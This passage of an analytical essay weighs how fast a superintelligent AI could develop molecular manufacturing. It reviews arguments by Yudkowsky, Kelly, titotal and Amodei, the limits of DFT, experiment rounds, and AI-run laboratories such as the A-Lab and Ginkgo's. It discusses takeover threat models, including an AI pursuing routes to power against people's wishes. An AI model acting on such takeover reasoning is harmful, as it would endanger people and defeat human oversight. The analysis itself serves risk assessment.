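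Now suppose all five routes depend on the same assumption, for example that the AI can predict how molecules behave with very few experiments, and that this assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each route has a 60 per cent chance of working, and if it is false, none of them works. Each route still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only 49 per cent. If one route fails, that chance drops to 28 per cent, because the failure is also evidence against the shared assumption.

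So if the plan fails because a supplier turns down an order, we learn little about the other routes. We learn a lot more if it fails because the molecules don't behave as the AI calculated. Routes to power that rely on human workers don't depend on the assumption, so doubts about molecular manufacturing hardly affect them.

### When the information is missing

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, coined "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he quotes a scenario similar to Yudkowsky's and says it confuses intelligence with work. Kelly accepts that an AI could become smarter than people and speed up science. But he argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading every published paper, and that even far smarter physicists would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without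 a collider.

The physicist who writes as titotal tested the claim about the apple in detail in a 2023 post. An AI could learn a lot from the first few frames. It could infer from the way patterns shift that it was seeing solid objects in three dimensions, and after a few more frames it could work out that the apple was speeding up at a constant rate. Another thousand frames of the same fall would then add almost nothing new.

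None of this would show that masses attract each other. By Newton's formula, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple roughly a nanometre in ten seconds. titotal gives a figure about ten times smaller, but no webcam could detect either. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The video would even seem to count against Newton, because the apples fall side by side without moving towards each other.

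The AI could suppose that something huge below the picture was attracting the fruit. But it could also suppose that the ground pushes or pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To tell these explanations apart, somebody has to isolate the force. To measure the attraction between two masses in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and a way to keep out draughts. titotal adds that the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory for Mercury's orbit differ by only about a hundredth of a degree per century, and that this kind of difference isn't visible in a video of fruit. At the end, titotal reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, so no theory of gravity had produced them.

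Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he only said the AI would be *considering* general relativity. Einstein began from the thought that someone in a closed box couldn't tell gravity from acceleration, which is the same situation as in titotal's spaceship example. A superintelligence might well think of that after three frames. But an engineer can't do much with a theory when thousands of others fit the data equally well. titotal also accepts that an AI could have found the laws of physics "way, way faster" than people did from the same experiments, and that no real AI would be limited to two pictures.

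A real AI would start with the whole scientific literature, and there is good evidence that people have missed things in it. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), points out that scientists knew about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives older examples. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, yet nobody is known to have flown in one until 1783. These cases show that a cleverer reader might have got there sooner. But they are all ideas that worked, and we don't know how many others looked just as good on paper and would have failed when tried.

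*Think Twice* also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 42 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they already knew his face, and picking one face out of 10,000 familiar ones takes only about 13 bits. Nobody could have drawn his face from those 42 pixels without already knowing it. You can learn a lot from a little new data when you already have the right possibilities in mind, so the study supports Yudkowsky only where an AI's background knowledge already covers the problem.

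Reasoning covers much more of the problem in molecular manufacturing than in Kelly's collider example. Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons and atoms in ordinary chemistry since the 1920s, and building a nanofactory would require no new physical law. An AI could still lack particular facts, such as which atoms are at the end of a microscope tip, what stray gas is in the vacuum chamber, or why an unpublished attempt failed, and it would have to look to find them out. How a given set of atoms will react, by contrast, follows from the known equation, though people usually can't solve it exactly.

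### When the calculation is too large

The equation is Schrödinger's, and its solution for a group of electrons is a *wave function*, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the whole group. One can use the wave function to calculate a molecule's energy and how it will react.

A water molecule has ten electrons. Each electron's position takes three coordinates, so describing all ten takes 30. To store the wave function on a very coarse grid, with ten points for each coordinate, we would need a number for every combination of coordinates, or 10³⁰ numbers. At one byte each, they would fill a billion billion one-terabyte drives. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of the entries repeat, but removing the repeats saves at most a factor of about 3.6 million. Each extra electron multiplies the total by a thousand, so a computer with a million times more storage could handle only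 two more electrons.

Intelligence can't shorten a list of 10³⁰ numbers, but it can help someone find a way to avoid needing the list, and chemists found several ways to do this decades ago. The most widely used is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for calculating how electrons, and therefore chemical bonds, behave. It rests on a 1964 proof by Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn that when a molecule is in its lowest energy state, the *density* of its electrons, meaning how concentrated they are at each point in space, is enough to determine its energy. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are, so describing it on the same coarse grid takes only a thousand numbers.

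The proof doesn't give a formula for getting from the density to the energy. Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham provided a practical method in 1965, which replaces the real electrons with imaginary ones that don't push on each other directly. It works like this:

1. Guess the density.
2. Calculate the average electrical pull and push that the nuclei and this density would exert at each point.
3. Add a correction for what the averaging leaves out, such as the way electrons dodge one another.
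4. Solve the equation for each imaginary electron separately, which takes 10 × 1,000 numbers rather than 10³⁰.
5. Add the electrons up to get a new density, and repeat until it stops changing.

An exact version of the correction in step 3 exists, but nobody knows a usable formula for it, so chemists choose from many approximate ones. With the common choices, the calculated energy barrier for a reaction is often off by a few kilocalories per mole. The error can be larger when a bond is half broken, which is the state mechanosynthesis has to control. More accurate methods exist, but with the one chemists usually treat as the standard, doubling the size of the molecule makes the calculation take about 128 times as long.

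A few kilocalories matter a great deal because a reaction's rate depends exponentially on its energy barrier. At room temperature, each extra 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes a reaction about ten times slower, so an error of 3 kilocalories per mole makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 150. If two reactions compete at the same site, an error of that size could easily lead to the wrong prediction about which happens more often.

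Drexler's method of conservative design is one way to tolerate such errors. Suppose a tool can cause one right reaction or one wrong one, and the wrong one must happen less than once in 10¹⁵ tries. The wrong reaction's barrier must then be about 21 kilocalories per mole higher than the right one's. If DFT might be wrong about that difference by 5 kilocalories per mole, the designer can use only reactions where the calculated difference is at least 26. An AI that worked this way could skip many experiments without a better theory of electrons. But it would also have to reject every reaction with a smaller calculated difference, which would further shorten a list of usable reactions that Smalley already expected to be very short.

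Yudkowsky uses protein folding as an example of people being too pessimistic about calculation. Critics used to ask him how even a superintelligence could predict it without planet-sized computers, and he remarks in *AGI Ruin* that he hears this less since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He is right that these critics wrongly assumed the problem required as much computing power as one method of solving it. But AlphaFold learned from a very large collection of structures that people had measured in laboratories, so experiments supplied much of the information it would otherwise have had to calculate.

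In some systems, even a perfect theory and a very fast computer could not predict far ahead. Amodei gives the example of three bodies orbiting each other, where tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. If errors grow tenfold every day, measuring the starting positions a million times more accurately adds only six days of prediction. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers an AI with unlimited thinking ability that still has to obey the laws of physics, and notes that any limit on it would also apply to less intelligent systems. This kind of limit matters less for machines than for weather or planets, because engineers choose designs whose behaviour doesn't depend on such small differences. A stiff robot arm jitters unpredictably, for instance, but its designer only needs to know how far it usually strays and how often it strays too far.

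### When the world is slow

An AI might know exactly which experiment to run and still have to wait for the result. Kelly gives the example of a cell's metabolism, which no one can speed up. He adds that people can speed up a simulation of a cell, but someone has to check it against real cells, which takes days, months or years.

Amodei agrees that there is a delay but expects enormous progress anyway. He borrows the economic concept of marginal returns, which measure how much you gain by adding more of one input while everything else stays the same. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He asks what would limit progress if intelligence were plentiful, and lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and customs, and the laws of physics. The AI he envisions would also plan and direct experiments, not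 just analyse other people's results.

He thinks such AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is "very skeptical" that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others and equipment takes time to design. He acknowledges that these are guesses, and they assume laboratories full of cooperative people. But he expects AI to become smarter than Nobel Prize winners, so his guesses are a useful check on Yudkowsky's figure of a week.

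In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy much more slowly, over decades, because people and organisations change slowly and because systems often become reliable only through use in the real world. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to test them for many years in gradually harder driving conditions, since mistakes on public roads can kill people.

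Much of the delay they describe comes from caution and regulation, which an AI acting against people's wishes could ignore, so their argument is weaker against a takeover than against an economic boom. Their point about reliability still applies. An AI that relied on robots to repair its power supply would need to know how the robots fail after a year of work, and it could find out safely only while people were still around to fix them.

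*Think Twice* replies to Kelly with four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose better ones. To use less material, it suggests dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of weights from the Tower of Pisa. As an example of running many at once, it describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds in one automated cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also suggests that a more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one would need a thousand to discover, but it cites no measurement of such a difference.

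Small experiments aren't always good substitutes for large ones. Surface forces that hardly affect a cannonball can dominate the motion of a microscopic grain, and a test on one tiny bearing won't show how a factory full of them heats up. But Kelly's point about cells doesn't carry over well to mechanosynthesis, because a chemical bond can form in about a trillionth of a second once the parts are in position. Nearly all the time in such an experiment goes into preparing the tool and surface and checking what happened. An AI could try to speed up those steps with better equipment or an automated laboratory.

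Running experiments side by side still helps when each result determines what to try next, but not as much. Say a researcher needs the exact voltage at which a reaction starts and has a million possible settings. If she tests one setting at a time and halves the range after each result, she needs 20 rounds. If she can test 999 settings at once, each round narrows the range a thousandfold, so she needs only two. She has then run about a hundred times as many tests to cut the number of rounds by a factor of ten. To be sure of finding the voltage in one round, she would have to test practically every setting at once.

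### Rounds and time

If an AI thinks so fast that its thinking time hardly counts, the earlier formula for the length of a project reduces to:

time ≈ rounds that must follow one another × time per round

The numbers in this table are only an illustration, not an estimate for any real project.

| Time per round | 200 rounds in sequence | 20 rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 7.7 years | 40 weeks |
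| One day | 200 days | 20 days |

Going from 7.7 years to 20 days makes the project 140 times shorter, because it has a tenth as many rounds and each round is 14 times shorter. An AI that managed only one of these reductions would still need more than six months.

Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about how many rounds of experiment an AI needs. If it can predict well enough to get nearly everything right the first time, each round can be fairly slow and the project will still be quick. At one round a day, his week would allow seven. titotal argues that more rounds will be needed, because an AI that hasn't isolated the right variable needs another experiment however well it reasons. Missing facts and calculations too large to do exactly add rounds, while conservative design and well-chosen experiments reduce the number needed.

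Kelly disputes both numbers. He expects science to need a great many experiments, and living things to make each one slow. *Think Twice* disagrees with him on both points. Amodei thinks AI could greatly reduce both the number of experiments and the time each takes, but that neither can fall to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor would add rounds of experiment that can happen only once a machine is in use, and these may be the slowest of all.

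The formula also makes it easy to overlook the time between rounds. Both titotal and Amodei stress that some questions can't be asked until somebody builds a new instrument. If the 20-day project had to stop once for six months while an instrument was built, the wait would last about nine times as long as all the experiments combined.

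## Tests of AI prediction and of laboratories run by AI

Biologists and chemists have used AI systems for several years to predict results, design molecules and choose what a laboratory does next, so there are now some measurements of how much experimenting this saves. It has saved a huge number of individual tests but much less time, because most of those tests would have run in parallel anyway and the remaining ones take about as long as before.

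### Protein structures

For half a century, the only reliable way to determine a protein's shape was to measure it. Biologists usually grew a crystal of the protein and worked out the shape from how it scattered X-rays, which could take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It first looks up related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with patterns learned from known structures. In a blind contest that year, its typical error was about a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

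AlphaFold is strong because it was trained on a narrow, specialised set of data that took decades to collect, as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* mentions. Most of the data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive started in 1971 that held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained the model.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's static shape. It doesn't predict how the chain folds into that shape, how the finished protein moves while it works, how much it will speed up a reaction, or whether bacteria will produce it in useful amounts. It is poor at predicting whether changing one amino acid will destabilize a protein. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules, but these predicted shapes are static too.

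The critics who had called protein folding the obstacle to Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario were wrong. But his 2008 version allowed only about a week to get from predicting folding to nanotechnology. People have now had good predictions for more than five years, and nobody has used them to build protein machines that build other machines. This shows that folding was one of several obstacles, since AlphaFold doesn't answer a designer's questions about motion, speed and assembly. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because the AI he imagined was far more intelligent than any research team.

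AlphaFold learned protein folding from an archive of about 100,000 measured examples. Nobody has such an archive for mechanosynthesis, so an AI learning it the same way would have to run the experiments itself or find another source of data.

### Designed proteins and the number of rounds

Structure prediction is mainly useful to protein designers as a filter. They can generate thousands of candidate sequences, predict how each would fold, and throw away the bad ones before anyone makes them.

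This has raised success rates a lot. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which led the field, was still testing tens of thousands of designs for each target protein, and usually fewer than 1 per cent of them worked. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) puts the typical rate today at 10 to 15 per cent, and describes a test in which the company's own Claude models did better. Claude had to design minibinders, small proteins that bind to a chosen target. It spent up to 48 hours running existing protein-design programs, and people gave it no scientific guidance after the first prompt. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

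Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets, and 354 of its 1,320 designs (27 per cent) bound to their targets. This share ranged from 22.6 per cent when the model Opus 4.8 worked on all its targets together to 35.1 per cent when Mythos Preview worked on them one at a time. Most of the targets were well studied, which probably helped. But on one target that Adaptyv had used in a public competition, 40 per cent of Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 3.7 per cent of the competitors' designs.

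What does a success rate like this mean for the number of rounds? If each design has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, a designer needs to test about 3,000 designs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If *p* is 25 per cent, she needs to test 11, which is over 99 per cent fewer. But a laboratory that can test 3,000 designs at once needs one round either way, so the higher *p* may save it almost no time.

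Suppose she is building a machine from ten new proteins. If she orders one design for each part, the chance that all ten work is about one in a million. If she orders thirty designs for each part and tests all 300 in a single round, the chance of getting at least one working design for every part is 99.8 per cent. This works only if she can test each part on its own. If the second part has to fit the first as it actually came out, the third has to fit the second, and so on, she needs at least ten rounds, however high her success rate is.

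The calculation is also valid only if failures are independent, and they clearly aren't. None of Claude's 90 designs bound to one target, a large and flexible bacterial protein with a smooth surface. If each design had really had a 25 per cent chance, this would happen about once in 175 billion attempts. Something about the target made the whole approach fail, and another 90 designs of the same kind would probably have failed too. It is also hard to predict where this will happen. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, an immune protein that several expert groups have struggled with, while the generally more capable Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic isn't sure why. If one of a machine's ten parts kept failing like this, the machine couldn't be completed until somebody understood that part better, which would take further rounds.

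Claude mainly shortened the design stage. A specialist used to need weeks or months to design a binder for one target, and Claude needed a day or two. Laboratory testing still takes weeks, so it now takes up most of each round, and an even faster designer could save only another day or two.

Binding is also a fairly modest requirement for a protein. Anthropic itself calls a strong binder just the first step towards a drug, and a part for a molecular machine would have to bind, release and move at the right moments.

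### Materials and reactions

With GNoME, published in 2023, Google DeepMind tried to do for crystals roughly what AlphaFold had done for proteins. It listed about 2.2 million predicted crystals and rated some 380,000 of them as the most stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the results and, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), found little evidence that the candidates were at once new, credible and useful.

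Making predicted crystals has been much slower than predicting them. *Beyond Structure* (2026) cites an estimate that chemists have made only about 2 per cent of the more than 50,000 crystals that earlier surveys proposed on the basis of DFT, the approximate method for calculating how electrons behave. Chemists probably never tried to make many of the rest, so the figure isn't a failure rate like the one for binders. But *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) also finds that predictions outpace synthesis by orders of magnitude. It adds that automated equipment has not considerably changed how fast chemists make and discover materials overall.

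I think proteins are so much easier than inorganic crystals because they can all be made in the same way. Whatever the sequence, a laboratory orders the gene and puts it into cells or a cell extract, where ribosomes assemble the protein. Each inorganic crystal needs its own recipe of starting powders, temperatures and heating times. A calculation may correctly show that a crystal is stable without showing how to make it, because the powders may first turn into something else and stay that way. *Human and LLM Collaboration* points out that published recipes often leave out important conditions, and that sometimes nobody knows which conditions matter.

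Some of the predictions weren't new either. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a paper by Juelsholt reporting that MatterGen, Microsoft's system for generating crystal structures, predicted compounds already in its training data.

The calculations behind this work have improved more than the synthesis. A learned force model is a neural network that takes the positions of atoms and predicts their energy and the forces between them. After training on many DFT calculations, it gives similar answers thousands of times faster. GNoME's network had a typical error of 11 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, or about 0.25 kilocalories per mole. This is well below the errors of a few kilocalories per mole that matter in mechanosynthesis, but it is measured against DFT and so excludes any error in DFT itself. It is also an average over whole crystals,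 which contain few half-broken bonds.

Other researchers have improved DFT itself by training a network to supply the correction that nobody can write down exactly. Microsoft reported in 2025 that its version, Skala, had an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole on a standard test of the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms. An error of that size in a reaction barrier would make the predicted rate at room temperature wrong by a factor of about five, while an error of 3 kilocalories per mole would make it wrong by a factor of about 150. Barriers are often harder to calculate than the energies in this test, and a diamond tool pressing on a diamond surface involves many more atoms than these small molecules.

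Still, Skala's training data came from very compute-intensive calculations on small molecules, not from a laboratory. This is a point in Yudkowsky's favour. Where physicists know the equation and can solve it accurately for small cases, an AI can make its own data and learn to handle larger cases without a large collection of experimental results like the Protein Data Bank. It would still have to check a few of the larger cases by experiment, because its training data doesn't cover them.

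### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that Claude had made the discovery with "only high-level direction" from Anthropic's scientists. Claude found the system by searching existing data, much as Amodei hopes AI will do with the scientific literature.

About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 for a closer look and wrote reports on the best 20. One copy found a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and checked the literature for earlier descriptions. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem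 repeat arrays* that the repeats give rise to separate pieces of RNA when the virus infects a cell. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, but nobody knows what it does. The claimed discovery was the repeats and a partner gene next to them. The enzyme was already known, as Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN (carried by Scripps News) that he had put drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems into a private Claude account. He doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took the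 work, and says he couldn't prove it. He says information about his research may have reached the model through training, but he thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" suggests.

Yoon and colleagues say their records show that Claude identified the family by looking directly at its DNA and recognising the odd repeats. This is some evidence that Claude didn't simply repeat what it had read, but it doesn't rule out that earlier training made Claude more likely to flag this pattern as interesting, or that the people who wrote the prompt had a good idea of where to look. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic has kept to its account. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching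 Normal Technology*, quotes the prospectus for the company's share offering a month later, which lists the finding among discoveries the company has made with Claude.

The dispute matters less than it might seem to the question of how many experiments AI can replace. Even if Anthropic is right about everything, Claude took a day to find something worth experimenting on, which might take an experienced scientist weeks or months, but it did not find out what the system is for. CRISPR also began with a puzzling row of repeats, and most of the work came after somebody had noticed them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work lies in getting from an interesting pattern to usable knowledge. Anthropic's scientists now have to do that work by hand. People do all the laboratory work in the programme, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*.

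### The A-Lab

An automated laboratory can take over some of that handwork. The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) that the lab made 41 new compounds out of the 58 it attempted in 17 days of continuous operation. Software used calculations and earlier literature to choose the recipes, and robots carried them out. If a recipe failed, the software used the result to choose another.

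The difficulty was identifying what the robots had made. The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction. In a process called Rietveld refinement, software calculates the pattern that a candidate structure would produce, compares it with the measured pattern, and adjusts the structure's details until the two match as well as possible. Experts usually check the result by eye. Szymanski and colleagues first had to correct the size of the calculated crystals used to produce the candidate patterns, because the version of DFT used tends to make chemical bonds slightly too weak.

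*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a critique by Leeman and colleagues, who questioned whether the automated refinement was reliable and said the A-Lab had neglected disorder. A predicted crystal may have two metals in alternating places, while in the real material the same metals may occupy those places at random. Chemists may have known the disordered version for decades. The two versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so software that considers only the ordered one can mistake a known material for a new one.

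In a 2026 correction in Nature, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged concerns about whether the compounds were correctly identified and whether they were new. The amended count is 36 compounds from 57 targets, because the team now calls four of the 40 reported successes inconclusive. The team also says that "new" meant only new to the system that made the predictions.

The success rate therefore fell from 71 to 63 per cent, a modest drop, and two compounds a day is still fast for this kind of chemistry. The loss of novelty is more serious for judging whether such a laboratory can discover things. Making the materials took 17 days, but settling what they were took more than two years. Much of that time was the normal pace of scientific publishing. An AI working alone could skip publication, but it would then have no outside critics to correct it when it misread a result, and it would use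 the mistake to choose its next experiment.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's laboratory

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, runs a laboratory in Boston where robot arms carry plates of samples between instruments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how the company and OpenAI connected the laboratory to the language model GPT-5. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, which is done by mixing the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA and about a dozen other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much there is by shining light on it.

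Each plate had room for 78 recipes, with four copies of each. GPT-5 designed the plates and the laboratory ran them. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them, and designed the next batch.

| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 146 | GPT-5 had no earlier results to learn from |
| Second | 32 | It had the results of the first round |
| Third | 64 | People added ingredients it had asked for |
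| Fourth | 48 | It got internet access, analysis tools and a rival team's paper, and people improved the cell extract and the DNA |
| Fifth | 62 | Much the same set-up |
| Sixth | 128 | Designs had to score well on a rubric that experts wrote |

In six months, GPT-5 tested about 29,500 recipes this way. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with the $698 the rival team had reported, and produced 27 per cent more of it per litre.

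GPT-5's recipes seem to account for only part of the saving. Over 90 per cent of the cost of the rival recipe came from the cell extract and the DNA, and Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed both at lower levels, with 25 per cent extract instead of 30 and a bit over half as much DNA. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that these smaller amounts account for 40 to 50 per cent of the saving. Most of the rest came from higher yields, which GPT-5's recipes helped to produce, but people had also improved the extract and the DNA by then. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when so much changed at once that it is hard to tell how much was due to GPT-5.

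GPT-5 reasoned well about some things. Before it had seen the rival paper, it suggested several cheap ingredients that turned out to be important in that paper. It was less clear whether a language model could tell which of its designs were worth running. In the first three rounds, another model, acting as lead scientist, graded the designs, but some of the best recipes came from designs it had graded low. Costs kept falling in the next two rounds, when the team picked designs at random.

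Software checked each design before the robots ran it. After this check, only two of the 480 plates had serious flaws. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well contained only two sugars.

People did more than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. In the first round, copies of the same recipe gave very different results, so staff tested the liquid handling by hand and changed several stock solutions that were clogging or coming out unevenly. They grew the bacteria, broke them open and froze the extract, and ordered large amounts of DNA from another company. They also ran the tests in small tubes by hand, and the $422 figure comes from those tests.

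The speed came almost entirely from running reactions in parallel. Each reaction takes about 20 hours, so running all 29,500 one after another would take 67 years. But GPT-5 had only five chances to use earlier results to design new recipes. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, and a reaction takes only 4 per cent of that time. More machines and a full stockroom could probably shorten a round to a few days, but it would still take at least 20 hours unless somebody found a faster reaction or a way to judge one before it finished.

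### Which experiments get faster

AI can already remove much of the wait for analyzed results. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two standard chemical measurements of one sample. Claude returned results in 23 and 19 minutes, and they closely matched those of the contract laboratory that had made the measurements. Claude was no faster at the task itself, since the laboratory's staff spend only about two minutes of hands-on work on one of these files. But the laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement because samples wait in a queue. An AI can avoid that delay by analyzing each sample as soon as it is measured.

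Laboratories run by AI help most with experiments that are small, all use the same equipment, and produce results an instrument can measure with little interpretation. Ginkgo's experiments with a glowing protein are close to ideal, and binder tests are nearly as good. The A-Lab's experiments with powders are less suitable because interpreting each X-ray pattern takes judgement.

Small tests can mislead, though. The recipe behind the $422 figure produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells where GPT-5 searched for recipes, probably because less oxygen got in. Some recipes that did better in the wells did worse in the tubes. When the team tried another of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, they detected no trace of three. Somebody has to repeat promising results at the intended scale and for the intended use, and those repeats are slower.

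Extra machines also help less when each step of an experiment depends on the result of the last, because they can run more such sequences at once but can't shorten any one of them. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* gives the examples of thin films, whose properties depend on how they were processed, and AlphaFlow, an automated system for multi-stage chemistry in which each stage affects what to do next.

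Automation speeds up experiments least when nobody has done them often enough to standardise them. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN that biology eventually needs a robot for the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student does almost by instinct, and that "we aren't really close". Anthropic says it is investing in hardware that would let its models operate physical devices safely. Early work on molecular manufacturing would involve many one-off tasks. Researchers have begun to automate the placing of single atoms, but nobody sells standard equipment, comparable to a 384-well plate, for pressing molecules against diamond.

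Even a well-equipped laboratory depends on what it can buy. GPT-5 proposed several enzymes to make the protein cheaper, but the team left most of them out because they weren't for sale.

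## Laboratory attempts to build with single atoms and molecules

People who attempt mechanosynthesis build their own equipment, usually around a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). Physicists have moved single atoms with these microscopes since 1990. In 2026 a Canadian company reported using one to place carbon atoms at chosen sites and then bond more carbon to them. This is the closest anyone has come to the operation Drexler described.

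### Moving atoms with a microscope

An STM has a sharp metal tip that hovers less than a nanometre above a surface. The two don't touch, but when the operator applies a small voltage some electrons cross the gap anyway, an effect physicists call tunnelling. The current depends very steeply on the width of the gap, *d*:

current ∝ e^(−2κ*d*)

For a typical metal, κ is about 11 per nanometre, so widening the gap by a tenth of a nanometre cuts the current to about a ninth. As the tip scans back and forth, a control circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current steady. Plotting those movements gives a picture of the surface in which single atoms appear as bumps.

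The tip can also push or pull the atom beneath it. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM slid 35 xenon atoms across a cold nickel surface to spell the company's name. Xenon barely sticks to anything, so the atoms were easy to move but useless as a building material.

In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues moved atoms that form strong bonds, using an atomic force microscope, which senses the force between its tip and a surface rather than a current. They pressed the tip gently into silicon to pull out a chosen atom, and they also put an atom back into a gap, both without applying a voltage. Five years later some of the same researchers wrote a pattern at room temperature by swapping atoms between the tip and the surface, so this kind of work doesn't require cooling. But they had little control over which atoms were at the end of the tip.

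A team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) showed in 2014 that software could move single atoms into place. According to NIST's *Autonomous Atom Assembly of Nanostructures using a Scanning Tunneling Microscope*, the software scanned a copper surface for loose cobalt atoms, calculated a path for each one to its place in a chosen pattern, and steered the microscope's tip to move it there. It made a square, a triangle, a circle and the NIST logo with no human help. These were all flat patterns of atoms resting on a metal, whereas a machine part needs atoms that bond to each other in three dimensions.

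### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Freitas and Merkle wanted to build with diamond. In 2000 they informally began what became the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group that by 2010 had 25 participants in four countries. Its *What is a Nanofactory?* lists four required abilities: forming bonds on diamond mechanically, assembling the resulting parts under computer control, running millions of assembly lines at once, and designing the machines. Under the group's schedule, researchers would master the first three by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030.

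The work began with calculations. One proposed tool was a small diamond-like cage carrying two germanium atoms, with a pair of carbon atoms between them. Carbon bonds less strongly to germanium than to other carbon, so if the tool pressed the pair against bare diamond and then withdrew, the pair should stay on the diamond. By September 2007 the group had used density functional theory (DFT) to analyse 65 reaction sequences and nine tool tips, including unwanted side reactions and the steps for reloading each tool.

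Moriarty, the microscopist who had criticised Freitas's proposal, agreed to test some of this. His experiments received about $3 million, began in October 2008 and were due to run for five years. In 2023 titotal, the physicist who tested the claim about the falling apple, asked Moriarty how they had gone, and reported that his team had abandoned diamond after ten months. By 2012 Moriarty and his colleagues were publishing on silicon instead, and one of their papers was about how the state of the microscope's tip affects its images.

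titotal also went through the Collaboration's publications, found only theory and computation, and concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead". That was a reasonable reading of the journals. But Freitas, Merkle and others were by then working with CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that was patenting its results before publishing them. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by the company's computational chemist Damian Allis, explains that patent applications had replaced journal submissions. The company's first experimental preprint appeared in August 2025, two years after titotal's verdict.

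CBN also had far more money than the Collaboration, which valued the time and equipment its members contributed at about $0.8 million a year in its best years. Mehr News Agency's *Canadian government investment in counterfeit-proof banknotes with nanotechnology* reports that CBN planned to spend $212 million on a five-year project, and that the Canadian government had put in $40 million. The Canadian Bank Note Company also funds the work. The stated aim was to give banknotes and passports features too small to forge.

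### Turning the microscope round

In an ordinary STM, nobody knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, and they can change whenever the tip touches something. This causes some trouble in imaging but much more in chemistry, because there the tip is one of the reactants.

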